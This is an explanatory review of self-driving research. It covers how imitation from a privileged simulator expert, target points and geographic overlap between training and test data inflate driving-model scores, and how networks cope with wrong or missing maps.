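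The journalist Fred Lambert (2026) points out in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Tesla trains on data from customers' cars whose drivers remain legally responsible. Tesla has also run robotaxis in Austin with no safety driver, so not all of its driving is supervised. Waymo calls the step from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit" and argues that no number of supervised miles can replace experience of driving without a human in the car.

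Waymo's head start gives it an interest in saying that, but supervision does hide what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken the wheel. Engineers can estimate this in simulation, but the record shows only a safe drive with one intervention. In the terms used earlier, supervised driving measures R1, the risk with an attentive human as the support, while robotaxi passengers need to know R0, the risk without that support.

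### Learning from a teacher that sees too much

Some support is present only during training. The driving model never receives it on the road, yet can still come to depend on it.

Researchers often train driving models in CARLA, a widely used simulator. Because human demonstrations are expensive, they write a program, called a privileged expert, to drive instead. It reads the exact map and every vehicle's exact position and speed directly from the simulator, so it doesn't need to interpret images. The researchers record it driving, then train a student network to copy its actions using only camera and lidar data. This method is called "learning by cheating", and it can produce almost unlimited training data.

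The expert acts on information the student will never have. Suppose the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. In the student's data, the car brakes for no visible reason. The student can't learn the true cause, so it might learn to brake near vans, to brake at random, or to treat braking as mostly unrelated to what the cameras show.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, identified three such mismatches, which they call asymmetries.

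The hidden pedestrian is a case of *visibility asymmetry*. To reduce it, they removed any road user outside the student's camera view from the expert's inputs, allowing for weather and time of day. They also removed any traffic light the cameras couldn't see. The student received no explicit speed limits, so they capped the expert's speed at the posted limit or the usual speed of nearby traffic, whichever was lower.

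*Uncertainty asymmetry* arises because the expert has exact speeds and accelerations, so it can safely turn through a narrow gap in oncoming traffic. A student that copies this turn with only rough estimates will sometimes cause a collision. The modified expert brakes near visible hazards even when it has not predicted a collision, and it slows down at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across traffic, it also treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

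*Intent asymmetry* means that the expert has a detailed route, while the student receives only a single point somewhere ahead. If the expert changes lanes to prepare for a later turn, the student cannot tell why.

Their first experiment dealt with visibility and uncertainty. They recorded new demonstrations from the restricted expert, matching the original data in amount and places covered, and trained the same student network on them. The network then drove in the simulator, where its actions affected what happened next.

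They measured the result with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a benchmark with routes of about 2 km, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long. The expert's own score stayed about the same, at 73 on Longest6 v2 and about 97 on Bench2Drive. The student therefore improved by copying an expert that drove no better than before but whose actions now made sense from where the student's sensors were.

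The gap between the two benchmarks comes partly from the way penalties multiply. If every infraction multiplied the score by 0.7 (an invented figure), a car that finished its route with one infraction would score 70, and a car with four would score 24. A short route leaves little time for a second mistake, so it can hide a weakness that would show up on a longer drive. The Bench2Drive score also had less room to rise.

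### Steering at the next route point

Intent asymmetry turned out to make supposedly map-free models depend on map information. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) examined why the best models in CARLA were completing most of their routes, even though a model trained by imitation should gradually drift off course. Each small steering error puts the car in a position slightly unlike its training data, where it is likely to make a larger error.

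All of them received target points, which are locations along the route supplied by a navigation system. The points are about 30 metres apart on average and, in CARLA, lie exactly in the centre of the lane. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of a model with target points and another with simple commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them. The version with commands completed 56% and made 0.86 route deviations per kilometre. Extra training on views from shifted and rotated cameras, a common remedy for drift, did not eliminate the difference.

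To find out how the target points affected the planned path, Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of their lanes. The path then headed for the nearest target point. In the training data, the expert always drives through these points, so steering towards them is nearly always right. This brings the car back to the centre of the lane when the point is close, but if the point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and can end up in the opposing lane. In one such case, the model predicted the road layout quite accurately but planned a path that cut straight across it, so better perception would not have helped. They concluded that these models "implicitly rely on accurate map information", even without an HD map.

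Nguyen and colleagues found that this target-point bias persisted even with their improved demonstrations. When a point lay far away, or behind the car in a roundabout, the car failed to plan a usable path. When a point lay in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the car steered aggressively towards it and ignored other vehicles and obstacles. These failures happened in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility could not have caused them.

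They traced the problem partly to where the target point entered the network. A small component near the end combined the point with an almost finished plan, so the point interacted little with the information about surrounding traffic and could easily override it. They removed that component and supplied the point earlier, alongside the sensor features. They then gave the model three points (the previous, current and next) to better indicate where the route was going.

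| Changes, each added to the ones above | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert, one target point added late | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert restricted to what the student can detect | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point added early | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Each score is an average over three trained copies. On Longest6 v2, the gain from the last step is small compared with the variation between copies, but the other gains are clearer. Restricting the expert produced more than half of the total improvement on the long routes and about a quarter on the short ones, where changing the target points produced most of the improvement.

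Cars with the new design had fewer infractions overall but strayed from the route more often, because they no longer snapped back towards the next point after a mistake. The shortcut had been useful in some situations, even though it was dangerous in others, so a developer who removes this kind of support has to find another way to provide its benefits.

All of this driving took place in a simulator. When Nguyen and colleagues added their simulated data to the training for three benchmarks built on recordings of real drives, scores rose modestly. But they used only the perception labels from that data, not the expert's driving, so the gains don't show that a restricted expert would help a real car. The two simulator benchmarks also use towns that appear in the training data. In a town left out of its training data, the final model scored 4.0 on a related measure, compared with 14.7 for a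 version trained there.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same problem affects models that learn from human drivers, but it plausibly does. A human can't see through a van, but someone who commutes down the same road may slow for a concealed school gate before any sign of it is visible. A network that copies this driver has the same problem as the student in CARLA, because nothing in the picture explains why the car slows. It might learn nothing useful from this, or it might learn to recognize that stretch of road.

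## Do driving models without maps memorize places instead?

A network has memorized a place if training on earlier drives there lets it predict features of the street that its sensors don't currently detect. This memory works somewhat like a stored map, but it is spread through the network's weights, so nobody can look up a street, check when it was surveyed or correct a mistake.

A network can learn to memorize places as a shortcut, even if nobody intends it to. If a brick church appears in forty training pictures and the lanes beside it are in the same position every time, the network can learn to locate the lanes by recognizing the church instead of detecting the painted lines.

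### The test streets were also the training streets

Researchers working on online mapping ran into this problem early. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples in the nuScenes dataset were within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities, the shares were 45% and 42%.

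These collections divide their recordings by time, which is sensible for testing whether a network can detect vehicles, because the vehicles change from day to day. But the streets stay the same, and all the driving in nuScenes covers only about 5 square kilometres, so the recording cars passed the same junctions repeatedly.

Lilja and colleagues made geographically disjoint splits, with training and test samples from different parts of the same cities. Every network they retrained on these splits did worse. On nuScenes, the mean average precision of the best camera-only network, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2. On Argoverse 2 it fell from 65.3 to 55.2. When they held out whole cities, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. The networks mostly kept their ranking, so researchers had usually been right about which network was better, but they had overestimated its performance.

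Their other results point more directly to memory. A network trained on the original split drew a road edge that was completely hidden in the pictures, and a lane divider on the far side of a row of trucks and barriers. It used pictures from a single moment, so it could not have relied on a view from a few seconds earlier. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many pictures from the same nuScenes drives. The extra pictures helped almost only on streets the network already knew, raising its score by as much as 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points on the disjoint one.

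Still, the fall from 72.7 to 26.2 probably overstates the role of memory, because a new district also has unfamiliar road shapes. A network that has seen few roundabouts may draw them badly wherever they are. To separate the two effects, Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, compared test samples within 5 metres of a training sample with samples farther away, with equally familiar road layouts in both groups. On the original nuScenes split, four networks' typical error was 24% to 57% larger for the more distant samples. On Argoverse 2, it was 7% to 22% larger.

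MapTRv2's typical error on nuScenes rose by about 25% in the matched comparison but more than doubled on a geographic split. So a good part of the drop in performance on geographic splits comes from unfamiliar layouts. The matched comparison may understate memorization, though, because a car 6 metres from an earlier route counts as "distant" even though most of the street around it is the same.

Mapping researchers have begun to report results on both kinds of split, as *ReSMap* (2026) does. In an extreme case, the network in *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) scored 90.1 on long-range maps inside the training area and 39.3 outside it. That network also receives an aerial photograph of each place, which is very easy to recognize because the same photograph is used in training and testing.

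### Driving well on nuScenes without looking

These results don't show that memory affects driving, because a car can drive well with a poor map. For years, the usual driving test on nuScenes couldn't have shown it either, because a model could score well without any view of the street.

The test is open-loop. It measures the distance between the model's planned path and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds, and checks whether the plan would hit anything. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied it to Ego-MLP, a small network without cameras, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Ego-MLP receives only the car's speed, acceleration and rotation (its "ego status") and a command such as "turn left". Its plans were 0.35 metres from the human's path on average. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model with cameras, averaged 0.46 metres when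 it also received the ego status, and both had a collision rate of 0.37%. An earlier network, AD-MLP, had produced a similar result, but it also received the car's past path.

The explanation is that 73.9% of the driving in nuScenes is straight ahead, so continuing as before is usually right. Li and colleagues then gave blank images to VAD, another end-to-end model. Its perception failed completely, but its plans hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, the plans became absurd. They also counted how often plans crossed the edge of the road, which the usual test did not measure, and Ego-MLP did worse than UniAD, at 2.9% against 1.6%.

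### How NAVSIM scores a plan

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) built *NAVSIM*, a harder benchmark, from recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. They removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, this strategy scores 22 out of 100, and the human drivers score about 95.

The model receives the sensor data from one moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulator moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing, because the simulator checks for collisions, but the other road users don't react to the car and the model can't correct its plan on the way.

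The result is the PDM score, or PDMS, named after the Predictive Driver Model, an earlier planning program that used the same formula:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
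- EP (ego progress) runs from 0 to 1 and compares the car's progress with an estimate of how far it could safely have gone.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) depends on how sharply the car accelerates and brakes.

A safe, comfortable drive with progress of 0.8 scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.92. If the same car comes too close to another vehicle, it scores (4 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.5. If it puts a wheel off the road, it scores 0. The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes, and researchers usually multiply the average by 100.

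The two multipliers make the score very sensitive to small position errors. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, a plan that followed the lane closely scored 0.98, while a plan a few decimetres farther left scored zero. A model that knows the exact edge of the road in advance therefore has a large advantage.

### Two copies of each model on the same scenes

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) give that Pittsburgh example in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, the original version of the benchmark, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Their geographic split cuts this share to 0.2% and keeps all four cities in both the training and test sets.

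They trained one copy of each model on the original split and another on the geographic split. Each split had its own test set, and one might be easier than the other (Ego-MLP, which can't recognize any place, scored *higher* on the geographic one). So they tested both copies on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The only difference they wanted to keep was that the original-split copy had often trained on *other* drives through the same place.

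Poh and colleagues tested three models that use sensor data. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar. Latent TransFuser (LTF) uses only cameras. DrivoR, which Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Driving on Registers*, uses four cameras and does not produce a map. Poh and colleagues added a version of Ego-MLP for comparison. They also checked whether a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres of each scene in the same direction, and found one for 6,769 scenes but not for the other 1,172.

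| Model | PDMS, original split | PDMS, geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the change in training data matters apart from memory, though a model with cameras might be more sensitive to that change. The last two columns are better evidence. If the original split simply contained more useful driving, the copies trained on it should have done better everywhere, but those with sensors did better only where a training drive had passed. Their advantage was largest within 2 metres of such a drive and disappeared beyond about 5 metres.

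LTF's negative figure means its geographic-split copy did better at places absent from both copies' training data. Poh and colleagues traced this to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. The geographic training set contains more driving from Singapore, which could be the cause, but their direct test of this explanation was inconclusive.

The different mix of cities probably does not explain the whole pattern. Within each of Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, all three models with sensors still lost more where a training drive had passed, though for DrivoR in Boston the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Las Vegas had only 41 scenes without such a drive, too few to support a conclusion. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each split, and every pairing of copies gave the same pattern. They trained DrivoR only once on each split, so its figures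 are less certain.

Most of the lost points came from scenes in which the models scored zero. The share of these scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. The average score over the other scenes fell by at most 1.4 points. DiffusionDrive lost the most points by leaving the road by half a metre or more, and DrivoR by leaving it by less. One would expect this if the original-split copies had learned where the edges of particular roads are.

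Memorization also affects comparisons between models. DiffusionDrive led LTF by 6.4 points with the original split. Its lead shrank by about a third, to 4.2 points, with the geographic split, which tested both models on streets that weren't in their training data.

### Roads that no camera could see

DiffusionDrive and LTF draw a map of their surroundings as an extra task, which lets researchers examine part of what the models have memorized. About 65% of the area they draw is outside the camera images or hidden behind something. Poh and colleagues scored the maps by intersection over union, the area where the drawn and real roads overlap divided by the total area that either covers. A perfect map scores 1.

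| | Road in view | Road out of sight | Lane centre lines in view | Lane centre lines out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, original split | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| DiffusionDrive, geographic split | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LTF, original split | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| LTF, geographic split | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Roads tend to continue, so a network can partly infer a hidden road from the visible scene. This is presumably how the geographic-split copies scored 0.48 and 0.40. But the original-split copies drew hidden lane centre lines slightly better than visible ones. Neither model uses pictures from earlier in the drive, so inference from the visible scene can't plausibly explain that result.

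Learning to copy human paths along a street seems to be enough for a model to memorize the street, even without the map-drawing task, which trains the network on the correct HD map of every training street. Poh and colleagues removed that task and retrained DiffusionDrive and LTF. DiffusionDrive's gap between the two splits hardly changed, from 5.6 points to 5.5, and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. LTF got worse on both splits without the task, and more so on the geographic one. These were single training runs, but DrivoR's result supports the same conclusion, since DrivoR never had a map task.

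Poh and colleagues also tested SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that draws its map as explicit lines, on nuScenes. With a geographic split, its mapping accuracy fell by 59% and the collision rate of its planned paths rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. The two copies of the model were tested on different scenes, so this result is weaker evidence than the paired one.

### Driving from memory alone

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took away DrivoR's cameras, deliberately gave it memories of the place, and measured how well it still scored.

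DrivoR normally condenses its camera pictures into 64 short lists of numbers that describe the scene. Löwens and colleagues computed these lists for every frame in the training data and stored them with the car's position and heading. At test time, their version, MemoryDrivoR, receives no pictures. It looks up to ten stored descriptions from within 20 metres, each from a different drive, along with where each was recorded relative to the car. A small network compresses these descriptions and passes them to DrivoR's planner, which Löwens and colleagues trained further to use them.

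Most of these memories come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They can show the road layout and how crowded the place tends to be, but not the van now in front of the car.

On NAVSIMv1, MemoryDrivoR scored 91.1. The normal DrivoR with cameras scored 93.7, and a version with neither cameras nor memories scored 72.9. Memories therefore recovered about 18 of the 21 points that the cameras contributed. With only one memory per scene, the model still scored 89.8. When the researchers replaced the memories with an HD map, it scored 86.6. They suggest that memories did better because a map doesn't record where traffic is usually dense.

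A car without cameras can avoid the vehicle ahead and stop at red lights partly by driving cautiously where traffic is usually heavy, since a slower car meets fewer obstacles in four seconds. Most of the rest comes from the ego status. In most of the scenes the researchers examined where the model stopped at a red light or a crossing, the human driver had seen the reason to stop and was already braking when the test began, so the model only had to continue. NAVSIM therefore contains a weaker form of the hint that made the nuScenes test so easy.

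Löwens and colleagues ran the same comparison on other benchmarks. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| RealEngine, open-loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

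RealEngine is a realistic simulator that reuses some NAVSIM scenes. In its closed-loop mode, the car's own actions determine its next speed and position, so the human driver's braking soon stops being a useful clue, and the model with memories fell well behind. When artificial road users were added to the scene, it did worse than the model with neither cameras nor memories. There were only 21 of these tests, so the ranking could be due to chance. But the result is also consistent with memories of a clear road making the model more willing to drive into a space that was now occupied.

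In Bench2Drive, each route begins with the car standing still, so the initial speed reveals nothing. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. Five of these were versions of a motorway scene in which another car merges ahead, and the car could complete them by always slowing down before the junction. Its score fell furthest behind the camera version's where the road was slippery, an emergency vehicle needed to pass, or there were pedestrians and cyclists. HUGSIM is also closed-loop and its drives can last almost a minute, but most of its routes are straight, and the memory version did nearly as well there as the camera version. Long drives aren't enough to expose memorization if nothing on them requires the car to react.

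### Where the two studies disagree

The memory experiment shows that a model can get a high NAVSIM score from memory, but not that ordinary models do. MemoryDrivoR received the memories and its exact position, while ordinary DrivoR gets neither and would have to recognize the place from its pictures.

Löwens and colleagues therefore ran a separate test for memorization. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the model there on NAVSIMv2, a later version of the benchmark. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, although it should have dropped if DrivoR had relied on remembered streets. They did the same with two simulated towns in Bench2Drive, and the score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorized locations are unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's performance.

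Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv1. Without Pittsburgh in the training data, both models lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

The tests behind these two seemingly contradictory results differed in at least two ways, one of which was the model. Poh and colleagues did not run the Pittsburgh test on DrivoR, so it might memorize less than the other models. But the results from their geographic split suggest that DrivoR does memorize. In Pittsburgh, the copy of DrivoR trained on that split lost 9.1 points at places where a training drive from the original split had passed and 1.4 points elsewhere.

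The other difference is the scenes. NAVSIMv2 has two stages, and the first uses real recordings. In the second, software generates artificial pictures from positions off the recorded route, and the traffic reacts to the car. NAVSIMv2 also uses a stricter score, which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) sets out. Leaving one's side of the road or running a red light can reduce this score to zero, as a collision can. Löwens and colleagues reported the result for both stages together. When Poh and colleagues tested DiffusionDrive and LTF on the first stage alone, the models lost 19 and 16 points in Pittsburgh, even more than on NAVSIMv1. Perhaps a remembered street helps less when the pictures are artificial and the car is somewhere no training car drove, but nobody has tested that directly.

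Chance may also play a part. The first stage has only 174 scenes in Pittsburgh, and the 95% intervals around those losses of 19 and 16 points are 13 to 17 points wide. The combined score is a different measure, but with so few scenes, its rise of 3.7 points is weak evidence against a modest effect of memory. That rise would be harder to reconcile with a loss of 11 points or more.

Holding out a whole city is an imperfect test of memorization because it removes the city's general character from training along with its particular junctions. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive, trained only on Boston, made plans that were 0.61 metres from the human path in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres from it in three districts of Singapore. But cars in Singapore drive on the left, so much of the difference could be ordinary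 distribution shift. Some of the 11 points lost in Pittsburgh may have a similar cause. The paired test on 7,941 scenes is more convincing because both copies trained in all four cities.

On recorded scenes, the evidence favours Poh and colleagues' view that models with cameras use memory of places, which raises their scores by a few points. That is compatible with most of what Löwens and colleagues found. DrivoR's geographic-split copy still scored 89.7 at places it had never visited, so memory is not the main source of its performance. On NAVSIM, seeing the road and remembering it seem largely able to replace each other. This would also explain why giving MemoryDrivoR its cameras back produced the same 93.7 as cameras alone.

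### Tests that could settle it

The easiest next step would be to score the two copies of DrivoR from the Pittsburgh test on the recorded scenes alone. If removing Pittsburgh lowers DrivoR's score there by several points, the second stage probably hid the effect. If the score doesn't change, the models really do differ.

A fuller experiment would train several copies of each model with and without particular neighbourhoods, keeping every city in the training data, and test them all on recorded and artificial versions of the same scenes. That would separate the effects of the model, the pictures and the city. It would take more work, because artificial scenes exist only for certain recordings and each new one takes one to two hours to build. A developer could run the same comparison on a commercial system before release. The research models in these studies had far less training data than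 Tesla's or Wayve's, and more data could lead a model to memorize each street less or to memorize more streets. The smaller drop on Argoverse 2 only weakly suggests that variety helps, because that dataset covers more ground than nuScenes but also has less overlap.

Both experiments would compare a model that remembers the street correctly with one that has no memory of it, so they concern R1 and R0. They would not measure Rw, the risk when the memory is out of date, which is what matters on the rebuilt street. One of Poh and colleagues' examples gives some reason for concern about that risk. The recorded HD map left out an area that appears drivable in the pictures. The geographic-split copies drew the area, but the original-split copies left it out, as the map did. What the original-split copies had learned about the place apparently outweighed what the cameras showed.

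Researchers could measure memorization by editing images of a street so that the lanes have moved, then comparing the plans of two copies of a driving model, only one of which had trained on the original street. If that copy steered towards the old lanes more often than the other, it would be making the same mistake as a car with an outdated HD map, but its developer couldn't fix the mistake by correcting a map.

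## What happens when the map is wrong or missing?

A car's cameras can pick up strong signs that a lane is closed while its software still concludes that the lane is open. Suppose the map shows an open lane and the software treats the map as 99% reliable, which is odds of 99 to 1. The cameras then detect a row of cones, a sight 20 times as likely if the lane is closed as if it is open. Bayes' rule says to divide the first number by the second:

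odds that the lane is open = 99 / 20 = 4.95 to 1, or a probability of about 83%

If the software instead assumes that 5% of such map entries are out of date, it starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the entry is correct. The same cones lower the odds to 19 to 20, a probability of about 49%. All the numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

| Probability of "open" from the map alone | After the cameras favour "closed" by 20 to 1 | After a second, independent reading of the same strength |
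|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 71% |
| 99% | 83% | 20% |
| 95% | 49% | 5% |

The top row shows a hard prior. In the other rows, a second reading helps a lot, but ten pictures of the same cones from the same camera provide little more evidence than one.

If about 1 map square in 700 is wrong on a given day, as estimated earlier for Pittsburgh, then a 99.9% prior that the map is correct is about right for an average street. But map entries beside traffic cones are out of date far more often than the rest, so the citywide figure is too high there.

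The software also has to choose an action when it estimates an 83% chance that the lane is open. If driving into a closed lane is 100 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, the car should slow down whenever the chance of a closure exceeds about 1%, and here it is 17%. So the car should brake even though the lane is probably open, but it can do so only if the planner receives that estimate, which often doesn't happen. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) points out that programs for predicting other vehicles' movements usually model the drivers' choices as uncertain and the map as certain. If the map then contains a bend that isn't there, the program predicts with high confidence that vehicles will follow it.

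### Giving a network a bad map

A neural network learns how much weight to give the map from training in which the map is usually right, not from a line of code that sets the odds at 99 to 1.

In *NavMapFusion*, Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw lane dividers, road edges and crossings from six cameras, guided by road lines from OpenStreetMap, a navigation map made by volunteers. The network starts with random lines and refines them in a few steps, using the map and then the camera features in each step. They tested it on driving data from the nuScenes dataset, in locations not used for training. The map made no difference over an area 60 metres long, but it helped over longer areas, where the cameras could see little. It raised mean average precision from 22.4 to 26.6 over 100 metres and from 6.1 to 9.6 over 150 metres.

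Monninger and colleagues then deleted road lines from the map at random during testing. Once more than 70% of the lines were gone, the network did worse than it did with no map at all, possibly because it treated gaps in the map as evidence that no road was there. They give an example from a dark street, where the network left out a side road that was missing from the map, but this is weak evidence because a network without any map missed the same road.

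Deleting some of the lines during training as well, a method called map dropout, made the decline more gradual. The researchers tried deleting 10%, 20% and 30% of the lines. The 30% rate gave steadier results when much of the map was missing, while 20% gave better results when the map was complete. They judged 10% the best choice overall because it added some protection against missing lines and reduced accuracy only slightly with a full map.

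Dropout can also be used to make a network rely more on the map. In their final version, Monninger and colleagues blanked out the *camera* features in 30% of training cases for this purpose. This raised the score from 26.6 to 27.2. The test that follows started from the 26.6 version, so it doesn't show whether the change also made the network more fragile.

In that test, the network received the map of a different place in the dataset, as might happen if the car badly misjudged its position.

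| Map supplied during testing | Trained on correct maps only | Trained with 10% wrong-place maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct place | 26.6 | 24.7 |
| Wrong place | 17.8 | 24.0 |

With the wrong map, the ordinary network scored well below the 22.4 of the network that has no map. In the terms used earlier, with lost accuracy as the measure of risk, Rw was greater than R0. Including some wrong maps in training prevented most of this loss. Oddly, a network trained this way and given a wrong map still beat the one without a map, perhaps because a map of the wrong street still shows what streets generally look like, or because the errors made the training more varied.

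The protection lowered the mapping score by 1.9 points when the map was right and raised it by 6.2 when the map was wrong. It would therefore improve average accuracy only if the car received the map of the wrong place more than about 23% of the time, and no usable positioning system is that bad. A developer who picks the network with the best average score will pick the unprotected one. The argument for the protected network has to be that a badly wrong road layout can kill someone and a slightly less accurate one usually won't, and developers can't judge that from a mapping score.

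### A map that doesn't contain the answers

An HD map poses a sharper version of the problem, because it already contains the lines the network is supposed to draw. Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *D2HDMap*, supplied something less complete. Their map holds only "drivelines", the invisible paths that vehicles follow along each lane. The network still has to find the painted lines, road edges and crossings with its cameras. They compared it with networks that received a full HD map, then took the maps away. These are the scores on a geographically disjoint split of nuScenes:

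| Map used in training | Tested with the map | Tested without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HD map | 80.7 | 38.4 | 42.3 |
| HD map and drivelines | 87.6 | 39.1 | 48.5 |
| Drivelines only | 44.8 | 37.8 | 7.0 |

Shon and colleagues suspect that the full map encouraged a shortcut, with the network copying the answers instead of learning to find them. The large falls seem to fit. But look at the scores without a map, which are nearly the same for all three, with the driveline network slightly *behind*. The networks trained on full maps had learned to read the road about as well as the other one. They fell further because they had more to lose. A large fall measures the benefit of a support, and on its own it doesn't show that the system is worse than its rivals once the support is gone. (For Argoverse 2, the researchers give two conflicting sets of figures, though the driveline network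 lost least in both.)

They also conclude that training with a map can improve results even when no map is available later. The best earlier score they cite is 35.6, from a network without a stored map, and all three networks beat it. That is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with a map, because they didn't train their own network without one from the start. Their system builds on *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025), which already includes cases without a map in its training and keeps a record of the network's own recent predictions. Either feature could account for a lead of two or three points.

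Even a correct map gives wrong positions if the car misjudges where it is or which way it is facing. A heading error of 5 degrees shifts a line 30 metres ahead about 2.6 metres to one side. Shon and colleagues added random errors to the car's position and heading, with standard deviations of up to 2 metres and 5 degrees, and compared networks trained with and without such noise. Training with noise raised scores by an average of 3.9 points across 11 combinations of errors, with the largest gain, 6.9 points, under the largest errors. It lowered the score by 0.3 points when the position error was half a metre and there was no heading error.

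Noise training reduced the harm from a misplaced map, but in 10 of the 11 combinations the noise-trained network still scored below 37.8, the driveline network's score with no map and an accurate position. The map isn't the only cause, because a position error also misplaces the network's record of its earlier predictions. Still, a car that detects a large error in its position might do better to ignore the map until it corrects the error.

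The experiment doesn't show whether training with noise reduces accuracy when the position is correct. The researchers appear to have trained a separate copy for each level of noise, so the copy they tested without noise was also trained without it. Monninger and colleagues found that training with map shifts of about 1 metre preserved full accuracy and let the network tolerate shifts of up to 3 metres. Training with larger shifts made it less accurate when the map was in the right place.

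### Choosing between the map and the camera

A network trained with dropout and noise still blends its sources, and the result can be worse than using either one alone. If the route goes left at a fork but the camera input points to the right, the average of the two paths leads into the barrier between them.

*SD-RouteFusion* (Voloshyn, Martens and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that uses a front camera, the car's recent motion and a navigation route to predict the car's own path over the next 8 seconds. It predicts one path led by the route and another led by the image, then a small extra network, the gate, compares them and selects one. The researchers included the gate because the route-led path "can fail catastrophically" when the map or the car's position is off, whereas the image-led path is more reliable close to the car but less precise far ahead. On 480,000 driving scenarios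 from Europe and the United States, adding the route to a simpler network cut the average error by 10.5%, and the full design cut it by 16.9%.

The image-led path is not a fully independent backup, though, because each half of the network also receives information from the other. A wrong route can therefore influence both paths, which might leave little disagreement for the gate to act on.

Sometimes the car has no second source to choose. *ReSMap* uses satellite images partly as a fallback for failed cameras, and acknowledges that new road markings or construction since the picture was taken would weaken the method. With the cameras out, the car can't tell whether a lane has closed since then, so it can't correct what the old picture implied.

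### An older test with missing lanes

A map can also do harm by limiting which possibilities the software considers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, tested three programs that predict where another vehicle will be over the next 3 seconds. They removed up to 10% of the map points near the path the vehicle actually took. Their own program's error grew by only 20% to 30%, while the errors of the other two, PRIME and DenseTNT, grew several times over.

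PRIME and DenseTNT build their candidate paths from the lanes on the map, so if a lane is missing, the correct path may not be among the candidates, in which case the program gives it zero probability. The third program combined 16 candidates from the map with 64 typical paths drawn from recorded driving, which don't need a map. The test was harsh because it damaged the map exactly where predictions would suffer most, but adding the typical paths was a simple remedy, and it improved predictions even when the map was intact.

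### Map scores are not crash rates

The experiments above measured how accurately a network drew a road or predicted a path, and none of them counted collisions. A mapping score gives a misplaced crossing just in front of the car no more weight than one far behind it, so a map could score well and still contain one bad line that sends a car into a barrier.

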